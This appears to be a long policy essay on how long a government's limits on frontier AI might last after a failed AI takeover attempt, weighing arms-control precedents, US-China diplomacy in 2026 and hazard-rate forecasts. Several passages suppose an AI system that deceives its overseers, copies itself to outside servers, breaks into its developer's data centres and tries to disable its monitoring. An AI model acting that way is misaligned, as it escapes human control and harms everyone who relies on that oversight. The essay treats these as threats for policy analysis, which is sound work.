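Amodei's change of mind is a small example of how quickly experience can change what seems reasonable. He wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Three years later, a contained incident at another company helped persuade him to propose a slowdown, although his own company was competing at the frontier. He had long worried about AI, so he is hardly typical, but an attempted takeover would give sceptical officials much stronger evidence than he had.

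The incidents of 2026 are a guide to how a government would make its first exceptions to limits on AI. Cyber defenders would probably get early access to restricted models, as they did in June, because they can point to attacks already happening. A minister could approve this use without letting any company resume training. The Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic suggests that the military would ask for much broader freedom and resent having to ask.

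The 2026 cases are a poor guide to how long the main limit would last. In June the government had a fairly clear test for lifting the order, because engineers could try the reported bypass again and see whether the new filter stopped it. After a takeover attempt, they would have to show that a system which had already deceived its overseers was no longer trying to gain control. A filter that worked 99 per cent of the time would offer little reassurance, and nobody yet has a test that could show whether the system had stopped trying. Officials who wanted to lift the ban would have to do so without such a test, or find a reason to accept the risk.

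## Restraint that depends on what the rival does

A frightened government could limit AI for as long as its rivals do the same. The argument that rivalry ends AI limits leaves out this option and includes only stopping alone or racing. President Kennedy set a similar condition in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Eight weeks later, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the treaty banning such tests.

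### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, designed a way to start such an exchange between enemies who distrust each other. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One state announces a small concession in advance, explains that more will follow, and invites its rival to choose a concession in return. It picks steps that the rival can see for itself, and carries out each one on the promised date even if the rival has offered nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a larger step. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists firmly enough to undo the gain and then resumes its offers. It always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so no single step can leave it defenceless.

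Small early steps prove little about a state's intentions, because an aggressive state can take them too without giving up much. Osgood expected trust to come from later, larger steps. A government that bans all frontier training within a month of an incident makes its biggest concession first, so it has little left to offer if its rival responds.

A government could make some of its limits unconditional and keep others to trade. It would lock up the dangerous model whatever the rival did, because it does that for its own safety. It would cap new training on stated terms, then tighten or loosen the cap according to what the rival did. Its nuclear weapons would still protect it from invasion, but Osgood's method of making small concessions and waiting for the rival to respond takes time, and the government's lead in AI would shrink while it waited.

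### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The fastest exchange of this kind began with a fear of losing control of nuclear weapons. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics, and President George H. W. Bush worried about who would end up controlling them. On 27 September he announced large withdrawals of American weapons without waiting for a treaty and called on Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev reciprocated eight days later. By comparison, START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two men had signed that July, took nine years to negotiate.

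| | United States, 27 September 1991 | Soviet Union, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-range weapons on land** | Bring home and destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines; take air-defence warheads away from the troops and destroy some |
| **Short-range weapons at sea** | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
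| **Long-range forces** | Take bombers off alert, with 450 missiles that START would have retired anyway | Take bombers off alert, with 503 missiles |
| **Nuclear tests** | No change | Stop for one year |

Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States finished its withdrawals by that July. Neither side let the other inspect what it had withdrawn or destroyed, and they never agreed on how many weapons there had been at the start. Western estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. Russia later said it had cut the stock by three quarters, while American officials accused it of keeping some land-based warheads it had promised to destroy.

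Much of the exchange has survived. The United States has not put its bombers back on routine nuclear alert and no longer has nuclear artillery shells. But Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, by American estimates, and says it has stationed some in Belarus since 2023. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines, which would return such weapons to sea in the 2030s.

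These initiatives are the best precedent for what might follow a failed takeover attempt, because both governments had reason to fear weapons slipping out of anyone's control. They responded to each other within days, without inspectors. However, the weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved in July, and American nuclear shells fired from Germany would have landed on people American officials no longer regarded as enemies. Both sides also kept thousands of long-range warheads. By contrast, a rival asked to stop training frontier AI would be giving up something that was becoming more valuable.

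### Reassuring a rival that fears the leader

A follower that joined a halt would remain behind, and the leader would still have its model weights. The follower might therefore want to know what the leader intended to do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. The paper uses "restraint" to mean limits on how a state uses AI. Promises to limit use could accompany limits on development but would not replace them.

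Their model has two states, a leader and a rival. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and the rival has to guess. The rival can start a war now, which is sure to harm it, or wait and risk domination, which would harm it more. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a war, the rival does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive and will act on it. The leader therefore has to bring the rival's estimate below that level, but does not have to remove all doubt.

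Ordinary signals of good faith work poorly in this model. An aggressive leader would make a large sacrifice if that gave it enough time to become dominant, so the sacrifice doesn't show good faith. A promise works only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. But a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state with far more powerful AI, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that even if the present leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, and power could change the leaders themselves.

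Some of their proposed measures need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and restrict the secrecy rules that cover weapons designed with AI. Other proposals are much more speculative:

- The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
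- Engineers could build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.
- An automatic mechanism could disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

Patell and Guest concede that these last three are far outside what the US government would now consider. A rival would also have to believe that the United States had no secret AI system exempt from the rules, and that approved American systems were not helping to build an unrestricted successor.

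A failed takeover attempt would weaken the measures that depend on how AI behaves. A government whose AI has just deceived its engineers would have great difficulty persuading a rival that the next system can be trusted to refuse an order to attack. Placing chips abroad would become somewhat easier, because a state that has stopped training has spare chips. Moving them would also make it harder to restart training suddenly, which would reassure the rival but worry the leading state's defence ministry.

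### Deterrence by sabotage

The state could threaten its rival instead of reassuring it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, either covertly, by spoiling a training run, or openly, by bombing a data centre. Rivals have a motive to do this because the AI would endanger everyone if the state lost control of it, and could let the state dominate everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position.

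If a government has stopped developing AI because it believes its next system might destroy it, its threat to restart is not credible. A threat to sabotage the rival's projects can be credible, because the government would not have to build anything it feared. It could keep its own limits for years and sabotage only the rival's largest projects.

The first difficulty is detecting a rival's advances. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the scheme has an "observability problem", because important advances can come from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. A state could miss an advance and fail to act in time, or attack over one that never happened. The problem gets worse if the threat of attack leads developers to hide their research.

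The other difficulty is escalation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no event so clearly marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting such thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no purely technical fix. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let one another see into those centres. Even so, a state whose training run was sabotaged might retaliate against power grids or satellites. Patell and Guest warn that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty, though they note that researchers differ widely on how likely preventive attacks are.

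Deterrence might also make accidents more likely. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi observes that strategic competition is a likely reason for somebody to risk losing control of AI. A state that expected sabotage might rush to finish before it happened. The state that halted may also have locked up the model that would be best at breaking into its rival's computers.

### A pause that both sides check

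The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a joint pause by the United States and China. Each country would stop on condition that the other did too, and would rely on inspections rather than trust to confirm it. This addresses the argument about rivalry most directly, since a rival that has verifiably stopped cannot overtake anyone. It also suits governments in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

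The main objections are practical. Inspectors could not rule out hidden copies of existing models, and in Gan's model a joint halt becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. A pause might therefore break down before it has lasted long enough to make AI safe.

One state also has to stop before the other. If the incident happens in the United States, Washington may stop within a month, but a verification agreement would probably take much longer. Plan A needs an arrangement for the time in between, and a limit with stated terms is the obvious candidate.

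### Limits with a release clause

A release clause specifies in advance what the rival would have to do for the limits to loosen. OpenAI added one to its safety policy in April 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

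An agreement to halt AI development that lets a state resume if its rival advances can deter the rival in a way that an unconditional halt cannot, because the rival would end up in a race instead of advancing alone. This works only if the leading state quickly notices the rival's advance and is not too frightened of its own AI to restart development.

A clause that ends the limits if a rival races ahead might also help them pass. Legislators who fear China could vote for a ban with such a clause and might refuse one without it. Once the ban is law, a general who wants it lifted has to show that China is racing ahead, not just warn that it might be.

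The people who want the limits gone may also be the ones who supply the evidence that a rival is cheating. A defence ministry could wrongly report signs of a secret Chinese training run, just as the American Air Force once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In 1938 the United States invoked the naval escalator clause with no evidence beyond Japan's silence about its shipbuilding. If each month brought a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a single one ended the halt, the halt would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 29 per cent chance of lasting two.

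Whether such limits last depends largely on what happens if the parties cannot agree on the evidence of a breach. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent for automatic penalties. Any party could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. The mechanism worked as designed but did not bring Iran back into compliance. An AI clause with the same default would allow development to resume whenever officials were deadlocked. With the opposite default, the limits would stay in place until an independent panel confirmed the breach.

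The clause could also lift only some of the limits. If the rival trained a model above the agreed size, the state might resume defensive cyber work but keep the ban on larger training runs. It could then restore the full limits if the rival stopped. This would follow Osgood's advice to answer an encroachment without abandoning the whole effort.

A release clause therefore makes restraint more stable if its trigger is narrow and outsiders can check it. "If China advances" is too broad and too hard to check, and a rival that has announced no limits would meet it on the first day. "If China releases a model as capable as the one we locked up" is easy to check, but such a model may arrive within a year, so the clause would work much like an expiry date. The best trigger would be the rival breaking a promise, which requires the rival to make one first.

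### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI dangers but have promised each other very little. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, President Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, the two countries still agreed to set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

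A government would need a channel for incidents on the day it stopped a takeover attempt. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would qualify for the US-China channel or what each side would have to report. The White House also limited how far the talks could go. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

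Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He said competition between the countries would not affect the agreement.

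That agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it would not slow AI development, and neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping to it. Few generals would want to hand a major attack over to a machine, so each side, as in the exchange of 1991, gave up something it probably did not want.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop restricted countries from using American chips through data centres elsewhere. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule covers sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

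Chip controls slow a rival's own research, so a state that wants to stop can safely wait longer. But they also make the rival less willing to stop, because it sees them as an attempt to keep it behind. A state could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified halt, but that offer may be losing value. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few of the H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was building its own (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

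### Would China stop too?

Chinese officials have taken the danger of losing control of AI more seriously in public than the argument about rivalry usually assumes. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay said no single country could manage such risks. The journal's website published a shorter version of the warning on 27 November, after the Shenzhen meeting.

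Xi has made the same point in milder language. In Washington he said AI development should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic researchers.

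None of this is an offer to stop. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who thinks the *Qiushi* essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An industry that hopes to automate its own research would give up a lot by pausing.

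Official media have also given Chinese readers a reason to distrust any American pause. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, the state-run Global Times ran a report by Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In it, Chinese experts described both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". When asked about the calls for a slowdown, a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

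The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's proposal asked for tighter chip controls on China, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge. The *Qiushi* essay blames repeated unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the great powers and holding up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chinese officials have a reason to say this, since they want the chips. But if their government believes it, it will see the same pattern in every American proposal.

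If the US government shut the country's most advanced AI laboratories, it would answer part of the charge, because it would sacrifice a lot and disprove Ma's prediction that no American company would slow down. But if it tightened chip controls in the same week, Beijing would probably conclude that Washington was protecting its lead while it fixed a fault. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". China would therefore probably agree to talk soon after an American incident, but it is much less likely to stop training unless it gets something in return or comes to fear its own systems.

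### What a failed takeover attempt would add

A takeover attempt could give China that fear. If an American system copied itself to rented servers, some of those servers might be in China or belong to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories use many of the same training methods, so their next models might behave the same way. The danger would be shared more immediately than in 1991, when most of the weapons at risk of escaping control were on one side.

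The United States would also have evidence to show China. The least sensitive would be technical traces the system left, such as the network addresses it used and the fragments of code it copied. Chinese engineers could search their own networks for these traces, and if they found a running copy, they would not have to rely on anyone else's account of what had happened. The United States would have a selfish reason to share the traces quickly, because a copy that survived in China could return.

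A test that Chinese laboratories could run on their own models would be more persuasive. If a Chinese system also tried to disable its monitoring or hide its activity, Chinese scientists could take their own finding to their leaders. Those leaders would find it much harder to dismiss as an American trick than a report from Washington, and it would bear directly on whether China's next training run was safe.

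The full record would be harder to share. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the logs how the system broke into its maker's data centres, and use the same methods. Investigators might have to describe how the company trained the model, which could help China build one. Revealing how capable the system was might itself encourage theft or imitation. The government would also be admitting that it had shut down its best AI, perhaps before telling its own military what it planned to do instead.

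The company would also want to stay silent to avoid lawsuits and angry investors, and officials would want to avoid explaining why they had missed the warning signs. But a government that stays silent loses its best chance of persuading its rival to stop. It also makes the rival more suspicious, since a state that halts without explanation could be hiding a disaster or a breakthrough.

The United States could show China some of the evidence without giving everything away. The two countries could invite scientists from a third to examine the records, or the Americans could let Chinese experts question a sealed copy of the system on computers that release only short answers. The second option would mean running the system again, and sealed computers are not yet secure enough to trust against a state. Beijing would also have to judge whether the Americans had staged the demonstration. The United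 States would probably share the technical signs and the tests first, because it would lose least by sharing them and Chinese engineers could check them at home.

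## Estimating how soon the limits would be lifted

A forecast of when a government will lift its limits can start from a hazard rate, the chance per month that a limit still in force is lifted. If the rate stays at *h*, the share of limits still in force after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), and half have been lifted after 0.693/*h* months. Gan uses the same method for catastrophes. At a rate of 1 per cent a month, the chance that the event has happened within a year is about 11 per cent, slightly less than the 12 per cent given by adding the monthly rates.

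### A rate from earlier arms limits

Eight earlier limits, from the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 to the landmine ban in states bordering Russia, give a starting estimate of the rate at which limits end. This rate is the number that ended divided by the total time all eight were at risk of ending. The total includes the months that limits still in force have lasted so far, because omitting them would overstate how quickly limits end.

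Five of the eight have ended. If the landmine withdrawals count as one case of 210 months, the midpoint of their range, the eight limits were at risk for 2,606 months, or about 217 years. That gives a rate of 0.19 per cent a month, at which half of such limits would last 30 years. Leaving out one case at a time changes the answer less than one might expect:

| Case left out | Rate per month | Half are gone after |
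|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 30 years |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | 0.15% | 38 years |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | 0.16% | 37 years |
| Ban on tests above ground | 0.27% | 21 years |
| Battleship ratios | 0.16% | 35 years |
| 35,000-ton battleship cap | 0.16% | 37 years |
| Renunciation of biological weapons | 0.26% | 22 years |
| End of airborne nuclear alert | 0.26% | 22 years |
| Landmine ban | 0.17% | 35 years |

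This stability is misleading. With only five endings, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 13 to 93 years, even if the cases were a random sample. The estimate also depends on what counts as an ending. If the few days of armed bomber flights in October 1969 count as the end of that limit, the figure for all eight falls from 30 years to about 18.

The estimate depends most on which cases are counted. The Soviet halt, the test moratorium, the 35,000-ton cap and the landmine ban were all limits on weapons that the armed forces wanted, and no treaty bound the main rival. All four ended, after a combined 277 months. At that rate, 1.4 per cent a month, half of such limits would be lifted in four years. Without the landmine ban, half would be lifted in 15 months. These four cases seem most like a halt on frontier AI, but anyone who selects them today already knows how they ended,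 which may bias the estimate.

Even the four-year figure probably overstates how long AI limits would last, because AI changes faster than warships or warheads. A 35,000-ton battleship posed about the same threat from one year to the next. Scher and colleagues calculate that inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the chip clusters they monitor to a third each year to keep the same check on what a rival can build. An unchanged limit would therefore weaken every year, and a government that kept tightening it would have to win the argument again each time. If AI required such decisions five times as often as naval building did, 30 years would shrink to six.

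The historical rate might instead be too pessimistic. Officials who feared that their own next AI system would seize control would have a reason to keep the limits, and Japan's admirals and Poland's generals never had that reason.

### A rate built from causes

Another way to estimate the rate is to list the events that could end a limit and estimate how often each might happen. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the method. A limit counts as lifted if the government resumes training or research on the restricted capability for any purpose, including secret military work.

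| Cause | No trusted verification | Trusted verification |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a rival's advance | 3% a month | 0.5% |
| Pressure for military exemptions | 2% | 0.5% |
| Fading public fear | 1% | 1% |
| **Total** | **6%** | **2%** |
| **Half are gone after** | **12 months** | **35 months** |

A monthly rate of 3 per cent means that a report alarming enough to end the limit arrives about once every 33 months on average. Trusted verification would make such reports rarer, and generals would find it harder to demand an exemption while inspectors were confirming that the rival had stopped. Verification would do little to stop fear from fading, so the rate for fading fear stays the same.

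The rate at which fear fades has the least evidence behind it. The 38-month American pause on gain-of-function research would suggest about 2.6 per cent a month, but case-by-case reviews replaced the pause, so its end doesn't show that people had stopped worrying. Public opinion may also matter less than officials' fear. Roussel and colleagues cite polling from 2023 in which about 60 per cent of people supported a six-month pause on AI development, but no government imposed one.

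Adding the rates assumes that the causes act separately, but they probably don't, since news of a foreign breakthrough would also help the generals. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because a rival's progress should worry officials more as the lead shrinks. Suppose the rate for reports of a rival's advance is 1 per cent a month for the first six months, 3 per cent for the next six and 8 per cent after that, while the other two rates stay at 2 and 1 per cent. Half of the limits would then be lifted within about 13 months, almost the same as before. But 79 per cent would survive the first six months, compared with 70 per cent at the constant rate, and only 15 per cent would survive two years, compared with 24 per cent.

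The legal form of a limit can also change the rate. None of the treaties Finke surveys names a condition that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single state may leave, often after a period of notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI, which would be added to the estimate. A fixed end date instead concentrates the risk in one month. Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to lapse would prepare beforehand to speed up.

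### What forecasters expect of a pause

Most published forecasts are about an agreed pause, which should last longer than a halt by one country. The best-known is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a joint pause, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that, in the project's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is 0.54 per cent a month, a rate at which half of such agreements would fail within about 11 years. The figure applies only if the two countries reach an agreement, and the scenario's writers individually give their plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

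They are no more confident about a complete halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that even a well-run one "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites as precedents the START treaties, which held for a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. It concludes that the two countries should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two.

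Friedman thinks this sort of planning underrates politics. Inspectors can find out whether a state has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and relative power change. Washington might reject an agreement that let China catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If he is right, an estimate of 2 per cent a month is optimistic even with good inspections.

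Other writers use shorter periods. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the American government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company relies on its own lead. These are planning assumptions about how much time each actor could provide. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor's analysis, assumes that an international agency enforces a two-year pause from 2028. It predicts that the pause will end in a messy compromise before anyone has solved the alignment problem.

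The estimates differ enormously once they are put on the same scale:

| Basis for the rate | Rate per month | In force after 6 months | After 12 | After 24 | After 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight arms limits | 0.19% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| *AI 2040*, for an agreed pause | 0.54% | 97% | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| Four most similar arms limits | 1.4% | 92% | 84% | 71% | 59% |
| Assumed causes, trusted verification | 2% | 89% | 79% | 62% | 49% |
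| Assumed causes, no verification | 6% | 70% | 49% | 24% | 12% |

For a country acting alone, the 6 per cent rate seems the most reasonable starting point, mainly because its rival could catch up within a year of a complete halt. Half or double that rate would be hard to rule out. Half of the limits would be gone within 23 months at the lower rate and within 6 months at the higher one.

### Three versions of the case

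A single date would also fail to distinguish letting a few defenders use a locked-up model from letting companies sell its successor. The table therefore gives separate ranges for three kinds of reopening. Each range covers the middle half of outcomes, so a quarter of limits would end before it and a quarter after it. The assumed monthly rate is in brackets.

| Situation | First exemption | Renewed military work | General release |
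|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear lead, visible rival** | 1 to 6 months (25%) | 5 to 23 months (6%) | 14 to 69 months (2%) |
| **Near parity, hidden rival** | 2 weeks to 3 months (50%) | 2 to 12 months (12%) | 14 to 69 months (2%) |
| **Takeover attempt harms both states** | 2 to 9 months (15%) | 14 to 69 months (2%) | 29 to 139 months (1%) |

In the scenario with a clear lead and a visible rival, the other country is six months behind and still sells its models, so officials can watch the gap close. Cyber defenders seem likely to wait a few months for an exemption. They waited only two weeks for the first exemption in June 2026, but the model they wanted then had not just attacked its own developer. Military work would probably resume around the time the rival caught up. If the government only slowed development, the rate for reports of the rival's advance might be 1 per cent instead of 3, and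 half of the limits would then last 17 months instead of 12.

General release would come much later, because officials would have no simple test of whether the next system was safe to sell. If a government exempted its armed forces from the start, as the European Union's AI Act does, the first two columns would not apply.

Near parity with a hidden rival is the worst case for restraint. The two countries are perhaps weeks apart, and the rival has stopped publishing, so almost any intelligence report could mean the rival is ahead. The 12 per cent rate for military work is the sum of three assumed rates: 7 per cent for such reports, 4 per cent for military pressure and 1 per cent for fading fear. General release would come no sooner than it would with a visible rival, since a government racing in secret has good reason to keep its best systems off the market.

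Gan's illustrative calculations also suggest that agreements between evenly matched countries would be short, even when both pay for monitoring. The agreement that lasts 18.9 months in the main example would last only 8 months if the follower got 61 per cent of its progress from the leader instead of 81 per cent, and 2.5 months if it got 41 per cent. Between countries with equal capability and compute, an agreement can last 12.4 months if it takes a 12-month lead to be decisive, but can't begin if a six-month lead is enough.

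A takeover attempt that harmed both states would give each its own evidence of the danger. This could happen if the system copied itself into both countries' data centres, or if their laboratories suffered similar attempts within weeks of each other. The rates in the table assume that this shared fear leads to inspections both sides trust. *Introducing Plan A* puts the monitoring technology these inspections need one to two years away, and Friedman notes that the project's own assessment found that core parts of the work had not started or were behind schedule.

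If trusted inspections had only an even chance of happening, and the rate without them were 6 per cent, half of the limits on military work would be gone in about 19 months instead of 35. The two governments could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let each other check it. In Gan's example, this makes the agreement more valuable to both and extends it from 18.9 months to 25.5.

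### Signs that would change the estimate

The earliest evidence would be the wording of the limit. The estimated rate of lifting should be higher for an order that one minister can withdraw by letter than for a law. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko applied survival analysis to American international agreements and found that treaties outlast executive agreements, which a president can make without the Senate's consent. Nyarko attributes the difference to how politically difficult it is to win that consent. A vote in Congress on AI limits might have a similar effect, because members who had publicly supported them would find it awkward to change sides.

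Over the next few months, the investigation would matter most. If other laboratories found the same behaviour in their own systems, fear would probably fade more slowly. If the company announced a fix and outside testers accepted it, the first exemption and general release would both come sooner.

Outsiders could see some of the rival's activity. A new model from the rival that matched the locked one would be the clearest reason to expect the limits to be lifted early. Large data centres give at least a few months' warning, and Finke reports that the fastest planned one-gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large power station, will take 12 months to build. Outsiders should move their estimate towards the hidden-rival case if leading researchers stopped publishing or large shipments of chips disappeared, and away from it if the rival let inspectors into its data centres.

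Preparations for military work might show up in budgets before anyone announced a change of policy. A defence ministry that hired researchers from the closed laboratories, or asked for money to run its own large clusters, would probably be getting ready to resume work.

Commercial pressure would build more slowly. Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as a reversible obstacle to restraint, but society's dependence on AI as hard to reverse. Lobbying in the first month should therefore change the estimate less than evidence that hospitals, banks or power companies could not manage without better models.

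The limit's survival would be evidence that the rate at which such limits are lifted is low, though weaker evidence than it might seem. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that monthly rates of 2 and 6 per cent are equally likely. If the limit is still in force after a year, the chance that the lower rate is correct rises only from 50 to 62 per cent, and after two years it reaches 72 per cent.
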